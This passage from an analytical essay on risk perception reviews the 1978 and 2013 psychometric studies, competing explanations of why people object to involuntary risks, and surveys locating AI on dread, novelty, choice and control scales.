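The experts' risk judgements were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, even though all four groups gave similar average ratings on the characteristics themselves. So the experts generally agreed with the public about which risks were involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but left those things out when they judged how large a risk was. Some arguments between experts and the public may therefore be about what "risk" means. For example, an engineer who calls a reactor low-risk and a neighbour who calls it high-risk could agree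 on every fact, including that the neighbour did not choose the risk.

### The study again, 35 years later

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risk and 42 judged benefit, and all of them did the other tasks. The sample leaned towards the Democrats, as the League probably had.

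The two groups ranked the activities in nearly the same order, even though they were very different and were surveyed far apart in time. The rank correlation between the studies was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for benefit. Nuclear power had become much less mysterious, falling from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth place, but people still dreaded it more than anything else on the list.

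Fox-Glassman and Weber again found two factors, but this time involuntariness loaded about equally on both. The next table gives the loadings for six of the nine scales, with the signs set so that a positive number always goes with the description in the first column.

| Scale | Unknown factor, 1978 | Severity or dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Severity or dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
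| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | -0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| New | 0.87 | -0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | -0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | -0.70 | 0.67 |

Fox-Glassman and Weber conclude that lack of choice and lack of control now contribute more to dread risk than they did in 1978. The jump from 0.03 to 0.65 may overstate the change, because loadings depend on where the analysis places its two axes, and the placement differs between the studies. The first axis runs in whichever direction captures the most variation. In 1978 dread was correlated with newness and ignorance, so the first axis captured a good deal of dread. By 2013 that correlation had disappeared, and dread fell almost entirely on the second axis.

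The multiplication rule avoids this problem, because the correlation it implies between two scales stays the same however the axes are rotated. For involuntariness and dread in 1978, it is $0.89 \times 0.67 + 0.03 \times 0.60$, or about 0.61. The same calculation for 2013 gives 0.46, and Fox-Glassman and Weber measured a correlation of 0.39. The link between involuntariness and dread seems, if anything, to have weakened. The samples are too small to be sure, but they don't support the idea that it strengthened.

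Fox-Glassman and Weber also used multiple regression, which estimates how perceived risk changes with one scale when the others stay fixed. A one-point shift towards "involuntary" went with 10.2 more points of perceived risk, which is a lot when the riskiest item, handguns, scored 77. But the same shift went with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit. They suggest that the benefit may explain the lack of choice, because the more useful a risky technology is, the more likely society is to impose it on everybody. Electric power had the highest benefit score, at 86, and most people have little say over the electricity grid.

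The 10.2 is less trustworthy than the 15.6. Simple correlations, which don't hold anything fixed, show the difference clearly. In the table below, the 1978 figures are from Fox-Glassman and Weber, and the 2013 figures are calculated from the averages they publish for each activity.

| Correlation across the 30 activities | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and perceived risk | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Involuntariness and perceived risk | 0.08 | -0.01 |
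| Involuntariness and perceived benefit | 0.24 | 0.63 |

People in 2013 saw involuntary activities as more useful and, on the whole, no riskier. The 10.2 points appear only after the regression adjusts for the other eight scales, and that adjustment is hard to make precisely. Involuntariness and controllability had a correlation of -0.80, so the data contain few activities that people choose but can't control, or control but don't choose. If those were the only two scales, that correlation would make the margin of error on each coefficient about 1.7 times as wide as if they were uncorrelated. With nine overlapping scales, the margins are usually wider still.

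In the regression, a one-point shift towards *more* control goes with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, the opposite of what most people who write about risk perception would predict. But in these data, each extra point of involuntariness also comes with about 0.7 points less control. That drop in control would lower perceived risk by about 10.6 points, which almost exactly cancels the 10.2-point increase associated with involuntariness. The two coefficients make sense only as a pair, so it would be unwise to quote either one alone as the effect of choice or of control.

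Recruiting more people would not solve this. It would make each activity's average rating more precise, but the regression compares activities, and it would still have only 30 of them to estimate nine coefficients and a constant. Removing a single activity, nuclear power, changes the 2013 correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk from about zero to -0.18.

In the 1978 study, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted it made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. People also judged the present risk acceptable two-thirds of the time, up from 40% in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably because many of the activities had become safer, and they note that the share of Americans who smoke had fallen from 34% to 19%.

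That may explain the contentment, but not the individual answers, some of which are very strange. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet people on average wanted them hardly any safer. The people who had judged risk wanted skiing, with a perceived risk of only 29, to be 12.1 times safer. If two-thirds of them had called skiing acceptable, as people did for the activities overall, the rest would have had to ask for roughly an 1,800-fold improvement. A few enormous answers may have distorted the average, even though Fox-Glassman and Weber used a type of average that limits their effect.

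Dividing by these numbers gives handguns an acceptable risk of 67.7 and skiing one of 2.4. Taken literally, these figures mean that participants would accept 28 times as much risk from handguns as from skiing, even though they rated skiing as more voluntary. The definition of "acceptable" may better explain the handgun answers, because it required participants to weigh extra safety against the drawbacks of restrictions. Someone who thinks handguns are very dangerous but opposes gun control would have to answer that the present risk is acceptable.

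## Is it the lack of choice that people object to, or what comes with it?

Suppose two neighbours live beside the same chemical plant. One bought her house last year, knowing about the plant, and paid less because of it. The other had lived there for decades when a company built the plant without asking him. An explosion would threaten both equally, and neither could prevent it. If he objects to the plant more than she does, the difference can't come from the size of the disaster or from a lack of control, because those are the same for both. It might come from his lack of choice, but it might also come from the discount she got and he didn't, or from a belief that the company wronged him.

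Starr's accident statistics couldn't separate these possibilities, and neither could the early rating surveys. There are three main accounts of why people object to involuntary risks:

- On the choice account, people mind the lack of choice in itself, even if nothing else about the risk is worse.
- On the proxy account, people mostly mind other things that tend to accompany a lack of choice, such as a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and unfairness.
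- On the wrongdoing account, people are judging what someone did. They think it wrong to impose a danger on others, and they respond with anger more than fear.

The accounts differ about what would reduce the second neighbour's objection. If choice matters in itself, an offer to pay the full cost of moving should help even if he turns it down. If he minds what came with the lack of choice, a smaller chemical tank or a share of the profits should help, even though neither gives him more choice. If he is angry about being wronged, an honest apology might help without changing the danger or his options.

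More than one account of why people object to imposed risks could be true, since the accounts may explain different reactions. Someone living near an industrial plant could think it dangerous because it might explode, and also be angry because nobody asked for their consent.

### Varying choice and nothing else

Everyday experience gives some support to the idea that people object to the lack of choice itself. A diner who would have ordered the fish may still resent a companion who orders it for her. If people want to make their own decisions even when the result would be the same, they may also want to decide for themselves whether to accept a danger.

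Testing this requires an experiment in which some people choose a risk, others receive the same risk without choosing it, and nothing else differs. Renn and Schlupp, in *Results of a Comparative Survey on the Psychological Perception of Technology*, describe one that came close, at the nuclear research centre in Jülich, West Germany. The experimenter asked two randomly selected groups to help test three capsule coatings that would dissolve unusually quickly in the stomach. The experimenter said that one coating was radioactive, one bacterial and one acid, and that none posed any risk to health. In fact, all three capsules were the same commercial vitamin tablet. People in one group chose their own capsule, and the experimenter handed one to each person in the other group. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about stomach pains, feeling ill and other discomfort.

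The people who had no choice complained of feeling unwell twice as often, on average, as the people who had chosen. This happened whichever coating they believed they had swallowed, although the "radioactive" capsule produced the most complaints in both groups.

The experiment separates choice from control unusually well, because nobody in either group could do anything about a capsule after swallowing it. The capsules also had no potential for catastrophe, and both groups heard the same reassurance. Renn and Schlupp called the result the first "unambiguous indication" that voluntariness affects how people perceive risk.

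"Unambiguous" seems too strong, though. Renn and Schlupp don't give the number of participants, so "twice as often" could mean 40 complaints against 20 or four against two. The experiment also measured discomfort, which is not the same as perceived risk. A person might feel queasy from nerves and still believe the capsule was harmless.

The way people got their capsules creates a more serious problem. Those who picked the radioactive one were presumably the people whom radioactivity bothered least. The experimenter gave it to others regardless of how they felt, including some who would have avoided it. So even among people with the same capsule, the choosers may have complained less because the capsule suited them rather than because they had chosen it. A better design would ask everyone to rank the capsules and then give everyone their favourite, but tell only half of them that their ranking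 had decided which one they got.

The choice was also limited to which capsule to take. The experiment did not compare people who could refuse all three with people who couldn't. The neighbour of the chemical plant would probably not feel much better if the company let him choose which of three identical chemicals it stored there.

Choice could also push perceived risk in the other direction. The psychologists Loran Nordgren, Joop van der Pligt and Frenk van Harreveld distinguish choosing a risk, which they call volition, from being able to control it. In *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception* (2007), they treat anticipated regret as a step between the cause and the perceived risk. People regret their own decisions more than things that happen to them. A person who picks the radioactive capsule and falls ill will think "I could have taken the other one", and expecting that thought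 might make the capsule seem more dangerous. On this reasoning, being able to control a risk would make it seem smaller, while having chosen it would make it seem larger.

The Jülich participants complained less when they had chosen, so if they felt regret, something else outweighed it. But the possibility of regret makes it harder to predict how choice affects perceived risk. Someone who chose a risk could feel calmer about it, more anxious about having made a mistake, or both.

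### What usually comes with a lack of choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1997 that when people call a risk "involuntary", they often mean that those who face it know little about it or would find it difficult or expensive to avoid. For example, someone may eat preservatives without knowing it, or a family may have to move house to escape a danger. If Sunstein is right, a regulator could set aside the word "involuntary" and ask how much people know about a hazard and how difficult or expensive it would be to escape.

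This may not count against the choice account, because someone with no information or no affordable alternative doesn't have much of a choice. Sunstein may have described what a choice consists of rather than something that accompanies it. Control and catastrophe are more clearly separate from choice. Airline passengers choose a risk they can't control and that could kill hundreds of people at once.

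However, such cases seem to be uncommon, and the proxy account depends largely on this. The rating surveys showed that people also call most of the hazards they consider involuntary uncontrollable.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tested this idea with ratings that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had collected from 175 people. They analysed the average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, leaving out things like terrorism and warfare. When they used involuntariness alone to predict dread, it had a standardised coefficient of 0.39. This means that a hazard one standard deviation more involuntary than another was, on average, 0.39 standard deviations more dreaded. They then added eight other variables:

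- the potential for catastrophe
- the threat to future generations
- whether the risks and benefits fall on the same people
- how new the hazard is
- whether the harm is immediate
- expected deaths
- economic benefits
- personal pleasure

With these in the analysis, the coefficient for involuntariness fell from 0.39 to -0.03. For perceived risk, it fell from 0.20 to -0.01. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that involuntariness may not matter in itself and may be a proxy for fairness or personal benefit.

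Personal benefit is an especially plausible candidate. People mostly take up dangerous pastimes because they enjoy them, and Gregory and Mendelsohn found that hazards that gave more pleasure aroused less dread, with a coefficient of -0.37. Skiing may seem less dreadful than food preservatives because it is fun, which may also be why people choose to do it. If so, its voluntariness would predict low dread without causing it.

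This is the best evidence for the proxy account, but it is weaker than the drop from 0.39 to -0.03 suggests. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about ±0.25 for the second coefficient, so the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.28 to 0.22. An effect of 0.2 would be more than half the original.

Holding the other variables fixed can also remove part or all of a real effect. Suppose that imposing a risk on people makes it unfair, and that the unfairness makes them dread it. Lack of choice would then cause dread, but a regression that held fairness fixed would show no effect, because the whole effect passes through fairness. The regression would give the same result if lack of choice and unfairness merely tended to occur together. Gregory and Mendelsohn's calculation can't show which is the case. The difference matters in practice because giving people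 a choice would reduce their dread in the first case but not in the second.

German surveys suggest that the importance of choice depends on the hazard. Renn (1985), in *Risk Perception*, describes separate analyses of nine hazards to find which features best explained how people evaluated each one. The most influential features usually concerned benefits, such as whether people gained from the hazard themselves, whether everyone gained or only a few, and whether a safer alternative existed. The possibility of catastrophe mattered most for nuclear power, and the possibility of long-term damage mattered most for pesticides. Choice counted in favour of electrical appliances. It was also prominent for habit-forming products, according to the report on the surveys themselves, Renn's *Man, Technology and Risk*.

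If choice had a large and constant importance of its own, it should also have stood out for nuclear power, which the same people regarded as involuntary. The pattern doesn't rule out that choice matters, because people may consider whether they chose a risk mainly when they could tolerate the worst outcome, and stop considering it when thousands might die.

Renn also concluded that people accept risks more readily when the risks and benefits are equally distributed. This fits the two neighbours, since the woman's cheaper house partly compensates her for the danger, while the man gets no compensation. On a proxy account, that lack of compensation could fully explain his objection.

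### Is a lack of choice a sign of catastrophe?

Involuntariness may stand in for a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, or unfairness, which are quite different concerns. If it mainly stood in for catastrophe, ratings of choice and ratings of severity should follow similar patterns, but some evidence suggests they don't.

Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, surveyed 1,838 people from 28 countries about hazards, using questionnaires worded either emotionally or neutrally. The emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change ratings of how severe the consequences would be, which had much more influence in the dread factor overall. Griffiths concluded that "dread" in these surveys is mostly an unemotional judgement of severity, and that the emotional part is a separate factor related to control and choice.

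That result may mean that feelings about a hazard have more to do with choice and control than with the number of people it could kill, which would fit the choice and wrongdoing accounts. But Griffiths varied the emotional wording, not the amount of choice, so the result could also mean that people's answers about choice partly express how they feel. Someone who dislikes pesticides might rate them as less voluntary for that reason, and the correlation between involuntariness and dread would then arise partly because feelings influence the ratings.

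Ratings of control and choice also separated from ratings of catastrophe in some surveys about recent epidemics. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports how Americans rated COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each on the nine usual characteristics. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality always belonged to one factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists always belonged to another. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four topics.

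For that half, people who thought their exposure was involuntary also tended to think they couldn't control it, but these opinions were largely distinct from how deadly they thought the disease or vaccine was. This supports the idea that a lack of choice goes with a lack of control, and is evidence against the idea that a lack of choice is simply a sign of catastrophe. The third factor did not appear for the other half, so the separation does not always hold.

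### Why averages can mislead

The epidemic surveys compare people who are rating the same thing, while Gregory and Mendelsohn compared the average ratings of different things. A pattern can be very strong in one kind of comparison and absent in the other, as these invented ratings from three people show. Dread is rated from 1 to 7 and risk from 0 to 100.

| Person | Dread of skiing | Risk of skiing | Dread of nuclear power | Risk of nuclear power |
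|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| Ben | 2 | 35 | 6 | 75 |
| Cara | 3 | 20 | 7 | 60 |
| Average | 2 | 25 | 6 | 65 |

On average, nuclear power is far higher than skiing on both dread and perceived risk, so the two go together when we compare activities. But among the three people, the correlation between dread and perceived risk is zero for nuclear power and for skiing. Cara, for example, dreads nuclear power more than Ann does but thinks it exactly as risky. We therefore can't use how much someone dreads nuclear power to predict whether they think it is riskier than other people do.

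Real data show a less extreme version of this. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, describe a reanalysis by Slovic's group of its own ratings of 30 hazards. Dread and perceived risk correlated at 0.68 across the hazards' average ratings, but the correlation across people rating the same hazard averaged only 0.19.

Part of such a drop comes from comparing people instead of hazards, but averaging people's ratings can inflate correlations even when the comparison is still between hazards. Marris and colleagues had people rate 13 hazards on nine characteristics. According to Willis and colleagues, the average size of the correlation between a characteristic and perceived risk was 0.53 when Marris and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings first, and 0.28 when they calculated the correlations separately for each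 person across the same 13 hazards.

Averaging has this effect because it cancels out the ways in which people differ. Suppose that each rating consists of a part that everyone shares and a personal part, which might be an unusual opinion, a misreading of the question or a slip of the pen. Let $r$ be the correlation between the shared parts of two scales, and let $k$ be the variance of the personal part divided by the variance of the shared part. If the personal parts of the two scales are unrelated, the typical correlation for one person is

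$$\frac{r}{1 + k}$$

In a large group, the personal parts nearly cancel out, so the correlation between the averages is close to $r$. With $r = 0.53$ and $k = 0.9$, the formula gives a correlation of 0.28 for individuals. So a difference like the one in Marris and colleagues' data could arise even if everyone shared the same underlying pattern.

It could also arise because people really do disagree. Kraus and Slovic asked 96 people to judge unnamed hazards from descriptions of seven characteristics. The characteristics explained about 94% of the variation in the average judgements. For individuals, the median was 69%, with a range from 27% to 98%. Some people seem to have followed the characteristics closely and others to have judged in some other way, which can't be seen in the averages.

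In the most extreme example, Renn predicted the average evaluations of nine hazards from six averaged variables, including voluntariness. The variables explained nearly all of the variation, compared with roughly 50% to 60% when he analysed individuals. Renn attributed the near-perfect fit to the statistical procedure. With six variables and a constant, he was estimating seven numbers from nine data points, so almost any set of variables would have fit well.

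Willis and colleagues had 30 people rate 34 environmental hazards, then compared the hazards using both the averaged ratings and each person's own ratings, so that only the averaging differed. The individual results were weaker than the averaged ones, but by much less than earlier researchers had often reported.

The figure of 0.39 for involuntariness and dread therefore describes how hazards differ in the opinion of an average rater. It does not mean that convincing someone a hazard is involuntary would raise their dread of it by that amount. People reading a message about a single hazard are like Ann, Ben and Cara thinking about nuclear power, and the pattern across hazards may not hold for them at all.

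### Anger at the people responsible

A family might die because a landslide buries their house, or because their landlord ignores cracks until it collapses. They chose neither danger. Their relatives would grieve in both cases, but we would expect them to be angrier in the second. On the wrongdoing account, people don't especially mind a danger they haven't chosen unless somebody is to blame for it, and research on involuntary risk has missed this distinction.

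Researchers have tested whether moral judgments matter by adding them to the usual rating scales. In one survey, 418 household members and 88 students rated 24 societal risks on 23 scales. The new scales covered morality (how reprehensible the risk was) and dispute (how much scientists disagreed and how controversial the public debate was). Dispute formed a separate dimension, but morality did not, because people tended to dread the same risks that they found reprehensible. Even so, morality and dread each had a strong and distinct relationship with perceived risk in both samples, while dispute and the unknown factor had little relationship with it.

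The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also found a moral element when he asked people about nuclear waste and an accident like Chernobyl. According to Willis and colleagues, his analysis produced the three usual factors and a fourth for "unnatural and immoral risk". Together, the four explained 28% of the differences in how risky people thought nuclear waste was and 20% for the accident. These totals don't separate out the moral factor's contribution.

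Both surveys show that people who think a risk is wrong also tend to think it is large. They don't show which opinion comes first, and they measured perceived risk, not anger. Peter Sandman, who advises organisations on talking to the public about risk, has focused on anger. He calls the probability and size of the harm the "hazard" and everything else that upsets people the "outrage". Outrage depends on things like whether people trust the authorities and have a share in decisions.

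In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) tested the effect of outrage with invented newspaper stories about a state environmental agency dealing with a danger to a town. Each story had two versions with the same technical information about the risk. The agency's spokesman was open and respectful in one version and evasive or contemptuous in the other.

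The first experiment had 86 participants from a New Jersey suburb, who read about leaking barrels of chemicals and a planned waste incinerator. The second had 156 participants, who read only about the barrels and had to answer from memory. The two versions of the story also differed far more than in the first experiment. In the hostile version, the spokesman refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the residents were furious. The table shows how readers responded when the spokesman was open and when he was not.

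| Story | Would feel angry | Would feel frightened | Seriousness of the risk (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels, first experiment | 43% → 85% | 38% → 52% | 4.18 → 4.59 |
| Incinerator, first experiment | 19% → 50% | 26% → 34% | 3.19 → 3.44 |
| Barrels, second experiment | 1% → 68% | 3% → 40% | 2.65 → 4.96 |

In the first experiment, only the increases in anger were clearly larger than chance would produce, as the wrongdoing account predicts. In the second, fear and perceived seriousness also rose sharply once the spokesman behaved badly enough.

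None of the readers had chosen the barrels in any version. In the second experiment, about 1% of readers expected to feel angry about the leaking chemicals when the agency was open and the residents were calm, so a lack of choice was evidently not enough to make them angry. It may have contributed in the first experiment, where 43% expected to feel angry even with the polite spokesman, but the two experiments used different texts and procedures.

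Readers may have rated the risk as more serious because they had reason to think it was. If an official won't say what is in the barrels, a sensible reader might suspect that the contents are dangerous. Sandman and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have been less inclined to believe technical information from a rude official, and suggest repeating the study with information from a neutral third party. The residents' fury could also have led readers to suspect a greater danger, since people who live near a danger might know something about it.

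In the third experiment, which was larger and more realistic, Sandman and colleagues gave 595 New Jersey residents a story about a spill of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent. They combined the answers to three questions, about how serious, important and worrying the risk was, into a single score. Readers of the version with the unhelpful agency scored 14.18 on average, and readers of the other version scored 13.42. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen reader from the first group would score higher than one from the second about 57 times in 100.

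The same change in the agency's behaviour affected readers' opinion of the agency much more than how large they thought the risk was. On a six-point scale, the average rating of how appropriately it had handled the spill fell from 3.71 to 2.50, or about 0.9 standard deviations. The slight effect on perceived risk may be partly reasonable, because the unhelpful agency also refused to test people's wells, which would leave them less safe.

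Sandman and colleagues also wrote a version in which the spill was about 100,000 times more dangerous, based on the poison's strength, the exposure and the number of people exposed. This had no detectable effect on the combined score, but it made readers judge the agency's behaviour as less appropriate, even though that behaviour was the same. People seem to expect more of officials when more is at stake, so the size of a danger can affect how wrong an action seems, as well as the other way round.

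Anger didn't make people much more willing to act. Readers were hardly more willing to spend $500 on testing their water when the agency was unhelpful, with averages of 3.36 and 3.16 on a six-point scale. In the first experiment, the incinerator story made many more people angry, but their average opinion on whether to build it moved only from 2.72 to 2.82, where 4 means "definitely not". Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998), which reports a later experiment, does add some support for the finding that outrage makes people consider a risk more serious.

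The stories were hypothetical and took only a few minutes to read. Sandman and colleagues suspected that a real dispute lasting months would make outrage matter more, though they had no evidence for this.

### How well the evidence supports each account

The wrongdoing account has the best experimental support, but mainly as an explanation of anger. Sandman and colleagues varied how officials behaved while keeping the residents' lack of choice the same. This produced large changes in anger in both experiments that measured it. The effect on perceived risk was much less consistent, ranging from more than two points on a six-point scale to almost nothing.

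The proxy account is strongest at explaining why some hazards seem riskier or more dreadful than others. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's data, involuntariness had no measurable additional effect once they accounted for benefits, catastrophe and other factors. But their data are averages across hazards, so they can't show whether a lack of choice causes unfairness or only accompanies it. The account is most convincing when it treats lack of choice as a proxy for lack of control, because control was associated with choice in the epidemic surveys even when catastrophe was not.

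There is little direct evidence that people object to the lack of choice itself. The capsule experiment is the closest to a clean test, but the way people got their capsules could also explain its result. It would still be premature to reject the idea, because researchers have so rarely varied choice by itself that little evidence would be expected either way.

The choice and wrongdoing accounts may also be impossible to separate completely. Sandman's polite officials had not put the barrels there, so readers could see the officials as helpful and blame the danger on bad luck or someone else. When a company knowingly exposes people to a danger without asking them, its failure to ask is both the lack of choice and the wrongdoing. Saying that AI developers never asked the public would raise both complaints.

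An experiment could separate the effect of lacking a choice from the effect of someone having taken it away by including a danger that nobody imposed. One group of readers could learn that a harmful gas seeps into their homes from underground rock, and another that the same amount comes from a factory whose owners never consulted them. Half of each group could also learn that the town had voted to live with the gas instead of paying to remove it. If learning about the vote reduced worry equally in both groups, choice would matter even without a wrongdoer. If it reduced worry only in the factory group, people would seem to care more about someone having taken their choice away than about having one.

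## Where does AI fall on the scales of dread, novelty, choice and control?

The 30 activities that people rated in 1978 and again in 2013 did not include AI. To predict from those studies how people will react to a message about AI, we need to know where AI would fall on the same scales. It might resemble nuclear power, which people dread and have little choice about, or an electrical appliance, which they choose to have at home.

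*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) calls AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". That sounds right, but the paper assumes it on the basis of theory. A few surveys have measured parts of it.

### Generative AI among seven digital hazards

The study closest to the classic rating studies comes from Italy. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. They said how risky each of seven digital hazards was, then rated it on nine seven-point scales. Five scales made up a dread score: whether the harm is uncontrollable, threatens many people, is terrifying, is fatal, and is something people take on involuntarily. The other four made up an unknown score: whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, how little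 workers know about it, and how little experts know about it.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

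Generative AI was easily the least familiar of the seven hazards. Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by their answers, and even the group with the most self-rated expertise gave generative AI a score of 4.1 for how unknown it was, compared with between 2.0 and 2.9 for the other six.

Generative AI stands out less on dread. Carbone and colleagues place it in the high-dread part of their map, but five of the other six hazards are there too, and three of them score higher. People also thought generative AI much less risky than having a password stolen. This may be because the questionnaire defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or videos and gave ChatGPT as an example. People who picture ChatGPT drafting an email have little reason to rate it as fatal.

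This is one of very few studies in which participants rated whether people take on an AI risk voluntarily, but it doesn't report that rating separately. The published dread score averages it with four others, and an average of 4.39 is compatible with any voluntariness rating. The other four scales would average 5.2 if everyone had rated generative AI as fully voluntary (1), and 3.7 if everyone had rated it as fully involuntary (7). Generative AI's dread score is 0.34 below malware's, and a difference of 1.7 points on the voluntariness scale alone would produce that gap.

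The older research mostly compared averages across hazards. Carbone and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing people who rated the same hazard. Those who dreaded generative AI more tended to think it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven. How unknown they found it had almost no relationship with how risky they thought it was (-0.05). So although novelty sets AI apart from other digital hazards, it doesn't seem to explain why some people think AI is riskier than others do.

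### AI is not one hazard

"AI" covers risks as different as those of skiing and food preservatives. People mostly choose to use a chatbot, but a job applicant does not choose to have an employer's software reject their application, and may never learn that it did. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model (one of the most capable systems) could kill people who had never used AI. A single rating of "AI" combines people's views of these different risks in unknown proportions.

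Catastrophe does not seem to be Americans' main concern when they rate AI in general. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). In the survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. When those who rated the risks as high explained why in their own words, they most often mentioned AI weakening human skills and connections.

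Some researchers have therefore divided AI into narrower topics. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the kind of work it does. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) divides it much more finely, into 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Its 1,100 participants matched the German population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person judged 15 statements picked at random, so about 230 people judged each one. They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

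The table gives average answers for seven of the statements, on a scale from -100 to 100. Brauner and colleagues did not ask about choice, so the second column is only a judgement based on each statement's wording.

| Within ten years, AI... | Could the person decline? | Likelihood | Personal risk | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | Usually | 39 | 2 | 29 |
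| carries out medical diagnoses | Sometimes | 47 | 21 | 32 |
| decides on medical treatments | Less often | 30 | 46 | 6 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | No | 25 | 58 | -30 |
| supervises our private life | No | 56 | 67 | -28 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | No | 18 | 57 | -24 |
| destroys humanity | No | -20 | 42 | -29 |

The helper that people can usually decline scores far lower on risk than the systems they can't, but it also scores far higher on usefulness, which could explain the difference just as well. The two medical statements are a closer comparison. When AI decides on the treatment instead of making the diagnosis, perceived risk more than doubles and usefulness nearly disappears. Both statements concern the same patient, and the main difference is who has the final say. But a wrong treatment can also do more direct harm than a wrong diagnosis that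 a doctor might still catch, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choice either.

In the 2013 American ratings, involuntary activities, such as the electricity grid, tended to seem more useful than voluntary ones. The AI statements in the table show the reverse. Everyone on the grid gets electricity, but a rejected job applicant gets nothing from the employer's software. If people tolerate some imposed risks because they share in the benefits, that reason will not apply to many uses of AI.

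The risk rating for AI that destroys humanity is hard to believe. People rated their personal risk from it at 42, below the risk from AI that makes hiring decisions. Some may have rated it low because they didn't expect it to happen, although likelihood and perceived risk were almost unrelated across all 71 statements, with a correlation of 0.15. People also rated AI that destroys humanity as slightly more useful than AI that creates valuable art, which scored -38. Perhaps some chose answers near the middle because they found the statement absurd. Quick ratings like these are probably more reliable for hiring software than for extinction.

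### How people weigh AI's risks against its benefits

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. On average, the experts rated AI developments as less risky than the public did (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against -5).

The two groups also weighed risk differently. Brauner and colleagues used regression to predict each person's overall opinion of AI from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit:

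$$\text{public: } \; \text{value} \approx -0.36 \times \text{risk} + 0.70 \times \text{benefit}$$

$$\text{experts: } \; \text{value} \approx -0.20 \times \text{risk} + 0.62 \times \text{benefit}$$

Each equation also has a small constant. The public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it about a third (the first coefficient divided by the second). There were so few experts that anything from about an eighth to a half would fit their data.

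The finding that risk had half the weight of benefit comes from comparing people. When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 statements, using the public's average ratings, the coefficients were -0.50 for risk and 0.71 for benefit, so risk had about 70% of the weight of benefit. On either calculation, perceived usefulness matters more to people's overall opinion of AI than perceived risk.

Across the statements, risk and benefit together explained 96% of the variation in overall value. That leaves very little for choice to explain by itself, as the proxy account would predict. However, people may already have counted a lack of choice when they rated the risk. The questions also overlap, since many people take "useful" and "positive" to mean nearly the same thing, and the two ratings correlated at 0.90.

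Perceived risk doesn't always deter people from using AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults in which perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of accepting AI. In some contexts, people who saw more risk were more willing to adopt it. The paper suggests that people who are open to AI pay attention to both its advantages and its dangers. That makes sense for a tool people can choose to use or stop using, but it doesn't follow that they would accept a danger they can't avoid.

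### Do people feel they have a choice?

Researchers seem to have asked very rarely whether the risks of AI are voluntary. Their surveys more often cover related ideas. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began with four questions: whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether countries should cooperate even if they lose some sovereignty. Predictability is close to the unknown factor, but none of the questions concerns choice.

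The most useful national figures come from Kennedy and colleagues, who asked Americans how much control they have in whether AI "is used in their lives". Thirteen percent said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. The question uses the word "control", but deciding whether to have AI in your life at all is closer to choice. On a separate question about control over *how* AI is used, 61% wanted more, up from 55% a year earlier, and 17% were comfortable with what they had.

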